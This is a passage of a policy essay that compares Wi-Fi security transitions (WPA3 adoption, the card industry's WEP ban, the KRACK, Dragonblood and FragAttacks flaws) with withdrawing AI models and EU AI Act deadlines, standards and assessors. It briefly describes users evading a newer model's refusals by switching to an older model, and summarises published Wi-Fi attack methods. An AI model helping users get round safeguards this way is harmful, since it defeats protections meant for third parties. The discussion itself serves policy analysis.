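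The Alliance barred WPA2, WEP, TKIP and transition mode from the 6 GHz band without disconnecting anybody, because no existing device could use the band. It also barred unencrypted networks, so a café that wants to offer Wi-Fi without a password on that band has to use Enhanced Open.

These rules protect only people who have moved to the new band. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla Finds a Slow Global Shift to Advanced Wi-Fi*, a June 2026 report on the internet speed-test company's figures, puts them at 1.7% of users worldwide.

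WPA2 appears to have no sunset date. When the Wi-Fi Alliance launched WPA3, Help Net Security's *WPA3* reported that WPA2 devices would "continue to interoperate and provide recognized security". The Alliance now advises people to buy and use only devices that support WPA3, but its security page gives no date for removing WPA2 from new products. The Alliance may have preferred not to promise one after what happened to the TKIP dates.

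### How many networks use WPA3

WPA3 has been mandatory for all newly certified products since July 2020, but only a small minority of networks seem to use it. In his February 2026 talk *WPA3 Deployment Challenges*, the wireless engineer Nayanajith put adoption at "~ 10% ?", citing another presentation from the same month. The question mark is his, and the slide does not define adoption.

Field surveys have found less use of WPA3. In 2026 Kaspersky, a security company, recorded 84,588 Wi-Fi signals around stadiums, airports and busy districts in the three Mexican cities hosting World Cup matches. IT-Online reports that 2.9% of the networks used WPA3. Kaspersky's *Wardriving assessment across Mexico* puts the share using WPA2 at 78% to 81%, depending on the city. More than 95% of the networks were in the 2.4 GHz band, so the survey provides little evidence about newer equipment on other bands.

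*In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines Wi-Fi security at factories, power facilities and other industrial sites. The team searched a public database of Wi-Fi networks for names containing words such as "SCADA", a type of industrial control system, and checked the locations on satellite images. Of the 1,087 networks they kept, 1.9% used WPA3, 5.8% used the original WPA, and 6.3% used WEP, which researchers broke more than twenty years ago. The database relies on volunteers, and some entries could date from as far back as 2020, so the present WPA3 share may be higher.

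Older figures are lower still. *Automatic Verification and Execution of Cyber Attack on IoT Devices* cites a 2022 study that found WPA3 on 13 of 21,345 networks in Cyprus. Adoption has probably grown since then, but these surveys cover places too different to show how fast.

#### Why a rule for new products works slowly

The Alliance's rule covers only new certifications, and the Alliance has no agreement with the owners of earlier products, who decide for themselves when to replace them. If owners replace one router in seven each year, about 46% of the routers in use on the mandatory date will still be in use five years later. Some of the replacements may also lack WPA3 because of the exemption for derivatives.

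Slow replacement explains only part of the gap, because many people already own equipment that supports WPA3. TelecomLead's *Wi-Fi 7 Investments Accelerate as Wi-Fi 6 Gains Market Share* reports that 28.5% of speed-test samples in early 2026 came from Wi-Fi 6 or Wi-Fi 7 connections. Certified products of both generations must support WPA3. In *Why is WPA2 Security Still Prevalent in the Enterprise?*, Coleman (2022) wrote that most business access points fully supported WPA3, but their owners mostly still used WPA2.

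A network can drop WPA2 without cutting anything off only when its last device that lacks WPA3 support has gone. If a home has ten devices, each with an independent 90% chance of supporting WPA3, the probability that all ten support it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. About two in three such homes would therefore have at least one device that could not connect if they switched WPA2 off. An office with hundreds of devices will almost always have a few old ones.

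Access points also matter because one old doorbell can keep a whole household's network open to WPA2, and the person who would have to replace it may not know it is the cause.

#### The compatibility problems of 2026

Transition mode should let old devices connect as before, but some fail to connect. *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026), from CableLabs, a research organisation for cable companies, explains why. A router in transition mode announces both its WPA2 and its WPA3 options. Under the Wi-Fi specification, an older device should ignore any option it does not recognise, but some devices misread the announcement and cannot connect.

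Nayanajith lists several versions of this fault. Some devices can handle only one login method in the announcement, others can handle no more than two, and some mishandle a second type of encryption. Wi-Fi 7 routers have made the problem more visible because they announce more options. A customer buys a faster router, finds that an old device no longer connects and calls the internet provider. The quickest fix is to go back to WPA2.

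The Alliance responded with another setting, compatibility mode. The router announces only WPA2 in the usual place and puts the WPA3 details in new, separate fields, which old devices ignore. But a phone needs software that can read the new fields to find the WPA3 details, and many phones that support WPA3 do not have it yet.

| Device | In transition mode | In compatibility mode |
|---|---|---|
| Supports only WPA2 | May fail to connect | Connects with WPA2 |
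| Supports WPA3 and the new fields | Connects with WPA3 | Connects with WPA3 |
| Supports WPA3 but not the new fields | Connects with WPA3 | Connects with WPA2 |

A household that switches to compatibility mode to get an old device working may move some of its newer phones from WPA3 back to WPA2. CableLabs also expects router makers to wait for phones to support the new fields, and phone makers to wait for routers to use them. It is asking manufacturers to add support anyway. The Alliance could prevent this delay by making the new fields compulsory from a set date, as it did with WPA3.

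In *WPA3*, Fellah (2026), an analyst who follows Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, thinks the gap between the specifications and what networks deliver is "wider than most people realize". The compatibility faults support that view. The Alliance tests whether new products work together, but it cannot test every new router against every device that people already own. CableLabs puts the number of Wi-Fi devices in use at more than 23 billion.

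### The card industry's ban on WEP

The payment card industry, by contrast, told businesses to stop using WEP. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the security rules for businesses that accept the major payment cards. The 2006 version of its standard allowed WEP on networks carrying card data only in combination with something stronger. In autumn 2008, the PCI Security Standards Council (2008) announced that it would end the use of WEP altogether by June 2010.

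American Banker's *New PCI Standard Aimed At Wireless-Terminal Security* reports that, under the new standard, shops could not install new systems with WEP after 31 March 2009 or use it in existing ones after 30 June 2010. That gave them about six months' notice for new systems and 21 months for existing ones.

Shops had kept WEP mainly because of old payment equipment, according to Wi-Fi Networking News. The Wi-Fi Alliance later had much the same equipment in mind when it let WEP stay in new access points until 2013. By then, the card industry's ban on using WEP for card payments had been in force for two and a half years. The Alliance may have been thinking of terminals that handled no card data, or of countries where shops were slower to comply. Even so, supporting such equipment was a poor reason to keep WEP in every new access point.

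The two organisations could act differently because they had different kinds of power. A shop that wants to take cards has to follow the card industry's rules, including for equipment it bought years earlier. The Alliance can only refuse a certificate to a manufacturer. The card industry also had a narrower job, because it had to remove WEP from systems that handled card data but could ignore home networks and the rest of a shop's equipment.

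It is unclear how many shops met the June 2010 deadline, but it did affect buying decisions. Hayes was trying to sell new Motorola devices to a customer that was thinking of satisfying the rule by switching its old devices from WEP to TKIP. Hayes wanted to know whether the card industry would ban TKIP next, hoping for a deadline that would persuade the customer to replace the old devices. No such deadline existed. A ban on one old method can lead users to adopt the next-oldest, so whoever writes the ban should also state which replacements will remain acceptable and for how long.

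A rule for users also puts the cost on people who did not design the faulty product. A shop that bought WEP equipment in good faith in 2002 had to pay for new terminals by 2010. The 21 months made this easier, since many shops would have replaced some equipment in that time anyway.

### Withdrawing an AI model

Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends mainly on who holds a copy of it. Some models are available only as a hosted service, which the developer runs on computers it controls and customers use over the internet. For others, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

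#### Hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer on the same day by switching it off. The Wi-Fi Alliance never had such control over routers. A legislator who sets a sunset date for a hosted model can therefore expect the date to take effect if the developer obeys the law.

An old model is hard to withdraw because customers have built their own products around it. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims, for example, has written detailed instructions for it, tested it on thousands of past claims and decided which results a person should check. A newer model may be better overall and still treat some claims differently, so the insurer has to repeat much of this work. The insurer is in a similar position to the household whose old device stopped connecting to a new router. The new model works as its developer intended, but the insurer's product depended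 on how the old one behaved.

Changing the model may also count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act, which would require a new conformity assessment for a high-risk product. If hundreds of companies use the same model, one sunset date could mean that all of them need reassessment at once. The notice period needs to allow for that, and for customers such as hospitals that cannot quickly change a tool they use every day.

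The card industry's pair of dates would suit hosted models. Nobody could build a new product on the old model after the first date, and existing customers would have to stop using it by the second. Developers could enforce both dates by controlling which accounts have access, and the number of customers left to move would start shrinking at once. Deadlines of six and 21 months might be too slow for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year, but the gap between the dates is worth copying. A model that turns out to be dangerous needs a much faster procedure.

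Some customers will have good reasons to ask for more time, but the history of TKIP shows why extensions need an end date. The Alliance's exception for old devices had no end date, and new routers could still offer TKIP more than a decade after the last devices that depended on it had been certified. A regulator could grant each extension to a named customer, for a stated use and a fixed number of months. It should also publish any change to the schedule and the reason for it, which the Alliance apparently never did.

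While the old and new versions of a model are both available, most users will probably choose the better one, but someone whose request the new model refuses can try the old one instead. This is the AI equivalent of a downgrade attack, and it means that better safeguards in a new model do little against deliberate misuse until the developer restricts the old one. The developer could remove the old model from services open to everybody but keep it available to customers who need it for an existing product.

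#### Downloadable models

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. It can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but an unknown number of copies will remain on private computers. It can also publish a safer version, but it cannot force anyone to switch.

This is worse than the problem of old routers in one respect, because a model file does not wear out. Routers eventually break or become too slow for their owners, and the replacements have newer security. People do abandon old models for more capable ones, much as they bought Wi-Fi 6 for its speed and got WPA3 with it, but someone who prefers an old model because it lacks safeguards has no reason to upgrade.

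A rule like the card industry's could still work for part of the market. A law could forbid employers to use a particular model for ranking job applicants after a set date, or a bank regulator could do the same for credit decisions. Employers and banks keep records and answer to regulators, so they would have reason to comply even if they ran the model on their own computers. The AI Act is more lenient, mostly exempting high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

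Such a rule would have little effect on somebody using a downloaded model for fraud or to write malicious software, because that person has no certificate to lose and is already breaking the law. A sunset date comes too late for this kind of misuse, so any test meant to prevent it must happen before the developer publishes the weights. A legislator can reasonably set a later mandatory date for hosted models, because the developer can still withdraw a model that later fails the test.

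## Having standards and testers ready before the deadline

A company can meet a certification deadline only if it has a standard to follow and, where the law requires one, an outside assessor to hire. The EU had neither when it passed the AI Act in 2024 and set deadlines for high-risk AI, and two years later it had to postpone them.

### How the dates slipped

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that date, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

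The original Act set start dates for the legal duties that did not depend on the standards being ready. The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. If the standards had been ready in April 2025, companies would have had 16 months to apply them to Annex III systems, but the standards were still unavailable by the summer of 2026.

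The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is the title of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then moved both dates.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, dates the regulation 8 July 2026, although Marcelin gives 29 May as the adoption date. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Parliament and the Council had voted in June, so companies knew by then that a postponement was coming, but any that meant to be ready in August would already have done most of the work.

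The Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a Spanish engineering news report. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. It came almost three and a half years after the request and about 13 months before the new Annex III date. The other standards were still in development that month, and the 2026 regulation sets no date for finishing them.

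Standards are often late. The IEEE finished its 802.11i security standard about ten months later than it expected, and the first AI standard came 18 months after the Commission's original deadline. Legislators should treat a standards organisation's date as a forecast and allow for a long delay.

### Why a missing standard matters

The Act states many of its technical requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy. A company selling a tool that ranks job applicants has to decide what to compare the rankings with, which CVs to test it on and how large a gap between men and women would count as a fault. A harmonised standard could settle such questions by naming a measure and a test.

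If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the company can still comply, but it has to choose its own tests and be ready to defend them. Two careful companies might choose different tests, and a regulator could later reject either one. Router makers would have been in a similar position if each had written its own test for WPA3.

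Outside assessors also need a common test. Without one, two assessors can disagree about the same product, and each assessment takes longer because the assessor must first judge whether the company's chosen method is sound. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the late standards to "necessitate more complex conformity assessment procedures".

Late standards also create extra work for assessors. Providers of biometric systems can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications. Until these exist, every provider needs a notified body to do the assessment.

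Regulated products have a similar condition. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it has followed the harmonised standards for that product. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications for all the Act's requirements for the AI system. EN 18286 alone cannot satisfy either condition, because it covers the company's procedures but not matters such as the system's training data and accuracy.

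Manufacturers may have to wait even longer for further standards that would simplify compliance by letting them show that they meet the AI Act and their own product law together. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request these standards, which are supposed to build on the AI standards already in the Official Journal. Only one AI standard has been published there so far.

#### Substitutes for a standard

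The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver. This is a good safeguard in principle, but Parliament and the Council listed delays to both the standards and the common specifications among their reasons for the postponement. A fallback like this needs its own deadline, early enough for companies to use the specifications.

Duties for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice instead. Marcelin notes that the code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

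Like WPA in 2003, the code is incomplete but was available when people needed it. It probably suits general-purpose models better than it would recruitment tools, because few companies develop the most capable models and they can discuss unclear points directly with the Commission. A small software firm with one product needs a document it can follow without such discussions.

Hurrying the standards also leaves outsiders less time to read drafts and object to them. This matters because the committees may end up deciding how much bias a recruitment tool can show and still pass, which is partly a political question. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards organisations work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November.

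### Finding enough assessors

Biometric systems are the only Annex III use that may need a notified body, so a recruitment company preparing for the new December 2027 deadline mainly needs standards, while a manufacturer preparing for the new August 2028 deadline may need both a standard and a notified body.

The European Commission must keep a public list of notified bodies, according to its *Article 35* page. There seems to be no published total of those appointed under the AI Act, but the number is probably very small because many countries were slow to set up the authorities that appoint them.

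A testing company must become a notified body before it can assess AI systems under the Act. Its member state must first have a notifying authority, which checks the company's competence and independence, then informs the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this last step.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, tracks which national authorities EU countries have appointed under the Act. In June 2026 it considered the appointments clear in nine member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. The rules on notified bodies had begun to apply in August 2025, so the original timetable allowed one year for governments to set up authorities, the authorities to approve assessors and the assessors to examine the first biometric systems.

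Medical devices may have the worst shortage. Team-NB expects that governments can start designating notified bodies only after the EU and national governments adopt further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. Team-NB forecasts bottlenecks towards the end and thinks the work is unlikely to be finished in time.

Team-NB's members have an interest in the outcome. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that the association wanted governments to rely on its members' existing designations and consider compensating them for rising costs. It had told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the Act. But its account of the sequence is easy to check against the law, and the slow start in most member states supports that account.

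The EU has the same difficulty with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products. Its rules on notified bodies began to apply in June 2026, and the whole Act applies from December 2027. According to *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, no body had completed designation when those rules took effect. The Cyber Resilience Act at least allows 18 months between the two dates, six more than the AI Act originally allowed for biometric systems.

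#### Counting assessors by type

Each notified body may assess only certain kinds of AI, so the total number of bodies would be a poor measure of capacity. The 2026 regulation added a list of codes to specify which kinds each body may assess. Eleven cover AI in different groups of regulated products, three cover biometric systems and eight describe the underlying technology. A body assessing software that recognises emotions in video would probably need both the code for emotion recognition and the code for systems that process images and video.

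Thirty notified bodies qualified for medical devices would not help a company selling face recognition. Some categories are also very broad. One code covers all generative AI, and another covers both AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and every emerging technology that does not fit elsewhere. A body could therefore hold the right code but have little experience with the product it is assessing.

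#### Using the assessors that already exist

The 2026 regulation lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess high-risk AI before they have an AI designation, if earlier checks on those bodies covered some of the same points. They must apply for the AI designation by late January 2028, 18 months after the regulation's entry into force. Where the product law allows it, they can make one application for both designations.

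This is a sensible way to start, but the timing is odd. In a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, Parliament and the Council describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months. On that reading, it would end about six months before manufacturers have to comply. The article only sets a date for applying, so a body that applied in time could perhaps keep working while it waited. The Commission should settle this well before 2028.

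The AI Office is newly responsible for assessing some systems, but this adds no assessors because notified bodies will still do the work. The same staff will have to assess those systems along with all the others.

### The order of work in Wi-Fi

The Wi-Fi Alliance's tests were also not ready when it announced that WPA would become compulsory. But each of its requirements took effect only after a voluntary period, and the shortest of these periods was about five months. The EU's first AI standard came out more than two months after the Annex III duties were originally due to begin.

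The Alliance could do the steps in order because it controlled nearly all of them, from the test plans to the deadline. Even when the IEEE was late, the Alliance could go ahead with the finished parts of the standard.

In the EU, Parliament and the Council set the dates, CEN and CENELEC write the standards, 27 governments appoint authorities, and private companies decide whether assessing AI is worth the expense. None of them can make the others hurry. A mandatory date also mainly pressures AI providers, who face penalties for missing it but cannot write a harmonised standard or appoint a notified body. The Alliance, by contrast, put pressure on itself when it announced a date for WPA.

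Fixing the date first may still be worthwhile, because without a date governments might never have appointed authorities and companies might have had little reason to work on standards. The EU could have kept that benefit and avoided some of the trouble by also setting earlier deadlines for the preparatory work, with a consequence for missing them. For example, the law could have required the Commission to publish common specifications within three months if the standards were not ready a year before the duties began.

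The voluntary period also let the Alliance see how many products passed, which tests caused trouble and whether the laboratories could cope, and it corrected its WPA2 tests during this time. Providers of high-risk AI now have about 13 months to try out EN 18286 before they need it. If the remaining standards appear in July 2027, companies will have about five months with them, the same as manufacturers had with WPA. But adopting WPA mostly took a software update, while an AI provider may have to collect new data and test its system again.

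### Systems already on the market

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that were on the market before the mandatory date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The Wi-Fi Alliance treated products already certified with WPA2 in much the same way.

According to the 2026 regulation's recitals, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the EU market, so it also covers identical units sold later. If a manufacturer sells its first AI-equipped scanner in May 2028, hospitals can still buy identical scanners in 2031, and none of them needs assessment under the AI Act.

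This suits scanners better than software. An online recruitment tool may have one copy and a thousand customers. If each new customer counts as another unit, as is presumably the case, a company that launches its tool in November 2027 can keep signing up employers for years without an assessment, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must complete the whole procedure first.

#### What counts as a significant change

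Article 111 does not define a significant change in design. The Act's original recitals treat it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". That is a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

Some cases are fairly clear. A new colour scheme would not count. An employer's hiring tool that also began recommending whom to dismiss probably would, because it would have a new purpose. Replacing the language model that reads the CVs would probably count too, if it changed how the tool ranks people.

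Regular retraining is harder to judge. An exempt system has never had a conformity assessment, so it has no list of planned updates to compare a change with. A company could make small changes every month for two years, each too minor to count, and end up with a very different product.

The rule may also discourage repairs. A provider that finds its exempt tool is unfair to older applicants might not fix it if doing so would make the whole Act apply to that tool. The Alliance avoided a similar problem by letting manufacturers recertify WPA2 products after a software change. The Commission could publish examples showing that narrow corrections don't end the exemption, while still counting the combined effect of many updates.

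#### Exemptions that end

The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed. A job centre's ranking tool will therefore have to meet the requirements, while the same tool at a private recruitment agency may never have to.

The EU was stricter about labelling AI-generated content. Providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Marking is a smaller task than a full conformity assessment, so a short period was reasonable. The deadline also shows that legislators can apply a new rule to existing systems.

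A final date for all high-risk systems to comply would have been better than an open-ended exemption. Many AI products change so often that they will lose the exemption anyway. Products whose owners have stopped improving them are the most likely to keep it, and that is a poor reason to excuse them from safety requirements.

### Was the postponement justified?

Parliament and the Council argued that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without making the rules work properly. This is plausible, because a company that complied without standards would have had to design its own tests, write documentation around them and perhaps repeat the work when the official standards appeared. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones.

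In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Her main objection is to the Act itself, which she thinks overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Finishing the standards would not answer that objection, but her remark about time is fair whatever one thinks of the requirements.

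Team-NB makes nearly the opposite criticism of the postponement. It points out that almost two years had gone "largely unused" for setting up designation procedures, and that one extra year for medical devices does not make up for the lost time. Both criticisms leave out that the regulation also created the common application for notified bodies, gave existing ones temporary powers and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies. These changes should help, but none of them produces a standard.

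The delay also leaves people outside the industry with less protection. Someone rejected by a faulty recruitment tool in 2027 can rely on existing law, such as the rules against discrimination, but the tool's provider does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight. Under Article 111, every tool launched between August 2026 and December 2027 can now stay exempt until its design changes, so the 16-month postponement could leave some products outside the rules for much longer.

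Repeated changes to a deadline can make companies less ready for the next one. In evidence to the Commission, Team-NB (2025) blamed frequent changes and extensions for uneven preparation among companies, which makes assessments more expensive. Companies that prepared early may wait next time to avoid spending money sooner than they need to, and those that saved money by waiting may do so again. Network operators similarly had less reason to trust the Wi-Fi Alliance's dates after it dropped its plan for TKIP.

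On balance, postponing was better than enforcing duties that few companies could confidently meet. But Parliament and the Council should have attached conditions. They wrote in a recital that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time", which gives standards committees and national governments no deadline.

Some of the dates the regulation sets for guidance are late. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of member states' comments on the proposal, one government asked for guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied. The final law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin, to publish a template for the plan for monitoring a system after sale, which providers must include in their technical documentation.

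### A readiness checklist

Whoever sets a mandatory deadline should also set an earlier date for checking whether the preparations are complete. Twelve months before the deadline is reasonable because it leaves time to publish a fallback or change the deadline without surprising anyone. For the EU's Annex III duties, that earlier date was 2 December 2026. The last column of the table shows the position at about that time.

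| What should be ready | How to check | The EU in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for every requirement | Companies can obtain and use the final versions | One, on quality management |
| A fallback if a standard is late | The Commission has published it or must do so by a fixed day | No fixed day |
| Authorities that approve assessors | Each country has named one and given it staff | Clear in 9 of 27 countries in June |
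| Assessors for each type of system | Enough have approval and are taking applications | No published total |
| Guidance with worked examples | Companies have it at least six months ahead | Some due only three months ahead |
| A rule for existing systems | It defines which changes end the exemption | Clear for identical units, vague for updates |
| A trial of the whole procedure | Several companies have finished it voluntarily | Possible only for quality management |

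If one item is missing, the regulator can postpone only the requirements that depend on it. It could keep the deadline for recruitment tools, which need no outside assessor, and delay only biometric systems. It could also enforce the quality management duty on time and add the technical requirements as each standard appears.

#### Calculating whether there are enough assessors

A simple calculation can reveal a shortage long before the deadline:

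years needed = systems due ÷ (assessors × assessments each completes per year)

Suppose 600 systems need outside assessment and 10 notified bodies can each complete 30 assessments a year. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones. At a combined 300 assessments a year, the bodies would need two years. The mandatory date should therefore fall at least two years after they start work, which may be long after the law passes.

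The true figure will usually be higher, because some products need a second review. In the Wi-Fi Alliance's sample timetable, half of all products did. If half of the 600 AI systems need a second full review, the bodies will have to complete 900 reviews, which will take three years. Companies working without a standard are more likely to submit incomplete applications, which Team-NB has warned will add review cycles.

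The regulator should repeat the calculation for each type of system, because some types could take longer than the overall average of two years. If 90 of the 600 systems are face-recognition products and only one body is approved to test them, that body needs three years even if it does nothing else.

It also helps to turn the calculation round and ask how many assessors a given date requires:

assessors needed = systems due ÷ (assessments each completes per year × years available)

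If designation for medical devices starts in early 2027, as Team-NB expects, and takes a year, the new notified bodies will have about six months before August 2028. If there are 600 systems to assess and each body can assess 30 a year, the EU would need 40 notified bodies (600 ÷ (30 × 0.5)). The temporary powers for existing bodies could reduce that number by letting some of the work begin earlier.

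Companies also tend to apply late. If 300 of the 600 systems arrive in the last six months, the original 10 bodies can assess only 150 of them before the deadline, even if the bodies had spare time the year before. A regulator can spread the work by setting different deadlines for different types of system, or by requiring companies to submit a complete application several months before they need the certificate.

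The law could let a company that applied on time keep operating systems already in use until the assessor decides. That would protect hospitals and other customers from an assessor shortage they did not cause. The extension should have a fixed end and exclude products with known serious faults.

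## What a certificate proves and what happens when a certified product fails

A certificate covers only what the assessor checked, even when standards and assessors are ready on time. Wi-Fi laboratories check that a device follows the protocol (conformance) and works with other makers' devices (interoperability). A WPA2 laptop can pass by exchanging the right messages with an access point and establishing an encrypted connection.

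The laptop is secure only if the protocol also withstands attack and the laptop's software implements it without exploitable mistakes. A conformance test gives little evidence of either, because it mainly tests how a device responds to other devices that follow the protocol, and attackers send messages that those devices would not. Mathy Vanhoef helped find three sets of flaws in Wi-Fi security, known as KRACK, Dragonblood and FragAttacks, which were published between 2017 and 2021.

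### KRACK: a flaw in the standard itself

A WPA2 connection opens with four messages between a phone and an access point. After receiving the third, the phone installs a new encryption key and sets its packet counter to the starting value. The counter keeps the keystream from repeating. Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no reply sends the third message again, and the standard required phones to accept the repeat. When a phone accepted it, the phone installed the same key again and reset the counter.

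*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that an attacker could cause this deliberately by blocking the phone's reply. The phone then encrypted new packets with a keystream it had already used, the same mistake that made WEP easy to read. Against WPA2's usual AES encryption, the attacker could decrypt and replay packets. Against TKIP, the attacker could also forge them.

Vanhoef found every Wi-Fi device vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Android 6.0 was the most vulnerable because it could end up installing a key made entirely of zeros, apparently because the standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. Windows and iOS 10 were not vulnerable to the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message, so a strict conformance test would have failed them and passed more vulnerable products.

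The handshake also had a mathematical security proof, published in 2005, which showed that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. Both remain true during a KRACK attack, but the proof did not model when a device should install the key.

The Wi-Fi Alliance required its laboratories to test for the flaw, gave members a detection tool and urged manufacturers to issue patches. Patched devices could still connect to unpatched ones, so manufacturers did not have to update everything at once.

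The new test could protect only products sent to a laboratory after it was introduced. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a talk at an Alliance meeting in Bucharest that October, Vanhoef (2017) warned that many phones and laptops would never get the update. He asked the Alliance to add basic fuzzing to certification. Fuzzing means sending a device malformed or unexpected messages to see whether it mishandles them. One check he suggested was whether a device with encryption switched on rejects unencrypted packets.

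### Dragonblood: flaws found before the mandatory date

The Alliance launched WPA3 the next year with protection against offline password guessing. In April 2019, about 15 months before WPA3 became mandatory for all new certifications, Vanhoef and Ronen's *Dragonblood* showed ways around that protection.

The main attack exploited the step that turns the password into a point on an elliptic curve. The device combined the password with both devices' hardware addresses and a counter, hashed the result and checked whether it gave a valid point. If not, it increased the counter and tried again. About half of all attempts failed, and which ones failed depended on the password.

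An attacker could sometimes learn whether a particular attempt had failed, from the device's response time or its use of memory. Every candidate password that would have given the opposite result could then be discarded. The attacker could repeat this with a new hardware address, and each observation removed about half of the remaining wrong passwords:

wrong passwords left ≈ passwords in the list ÷ 2ⁿ, after n observations

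Checking a leaked list of 14 million passwords against 29 observations leaves about 0.03 wrong passwords on average, so if the real password is on the list, it will almost certainly be the only one left. Vanhoef and Ronen calculated that searching a list of ten billion would cost less than $1 in rented computing power.

The attack required running software on the victim's own device when that device used the most common curve. Measuring response times over the air worked only on devices that offered certain optional settings. In a simpler flaw, one WPA3 program did not check a number it received during the handshake, so an attacker could impersonate the network and intercept all of the victim's traffic. The researchers also overloaded the processor of an expensive access point with fake connection requests, which took a lot of computation to answer because of defences against earlier timing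 attacks.

#### What changed before July 2020

The Wi-Fi Alliance's Q&A page *Does WPA3 remain secure?* attributed the problems to "a limited number of early implementations" that software updates could fix, and said that laboratories now ran additional WPA3 tests. The Alliance's *Security Update April 2019* (2019) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaws maliciously.

Vanhoef and Ronen thought the leaks were inherent in the handshake, and later events support them. The Alliance privately advised manufacturers that Brainpool, a family of optional curves, was safe to use. The researchers then found that patched software using those curves still leaked information about the password, and manufacturers had to fix their products again. The eventual solution was to change the protocol by redesigning the password step so that a device can calculate it once in advance. That change would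 not have been needed if careless programming had been the only cause.

Orr and Derham list the redesign of the password step among the changes of December 2020, five months after WPA3 became mandatory. A router certified in July 2020 could therefore meet the requirement with the original step and whatever patches its maker had applied. A newer phone falls back to the original step when it connects to that router. The Alliance ruled out the original step completely only in the 6 GHz band.

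Keeping the July date was still reasonable. Vanhoef and Ronen wrote that WPA3 fell short of the standards of a modern security protocol but considered it an improvement over WPA2. A delay would have let more new WPA2-only products onto the market. The Alliance could have done better by also announcing when products would need the redesigned step.

### Would open review have helped?

Vanhoef and Ronen blamed many of the flaws on how the Alliance had developed WPA3. They said it "was created without public review", so experts could not criticise the new features before their release (bit-tech, 2019).

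This is only part of the explanation, because the handshake at the centre of WPA3 predated it and had been designed in the open. Cryptographers reviewing a variant of the handshake for internet standards had suggested a change to the password step, but the designers did not adopt it. According to Vanhoef and Ronen, the change would have prevented most of their attacks. Open review might have brought the suggestion to the Alliance's attention, but someone would still have had to act on it. An AI standards body should publish the comments it receives and explain in writing why it rejected any serious ones.

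The Alliance does not seem to have answered the criticism directly, but it became more open. Its blog post *What's new in Wi-Fi security?* says that it had begun to include security researchers in the early development of standards. Its *Security Development* page lists protocols "now open to industry review", although one of the listed drafts is available only to active members of the IEEE's standards association. Orr and Derham told their audience that anyone could comment on the security specifications. They also described the Alliance's past approach as reactive, with fixes following each published attack.

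### FragAttacks: old flaws in nearly everything

Vanhoef's 2021 paper *Fragment and Forge* described three more design flaws, which affected every generation of Wi-Fi security from WEP to WPA3. Some dated from the first version of Wi-Fi in 1997.

One flaw concerned aggregation, in which a device packs several small packets into one larger transmission to save time. A one-bit flag marks the transmission for the receiver to unpack. Devices normally left this flag unprotected, so an attacker who could intercept a transmission could switch it on and make the receiver treat ordinary data as a bundle of packets. With some preparation, the attacker could make one of those packets their own. Vanhoef used this to make computers use a server he controlled to look up website addresses, which would let an attacker redirect their traffic.

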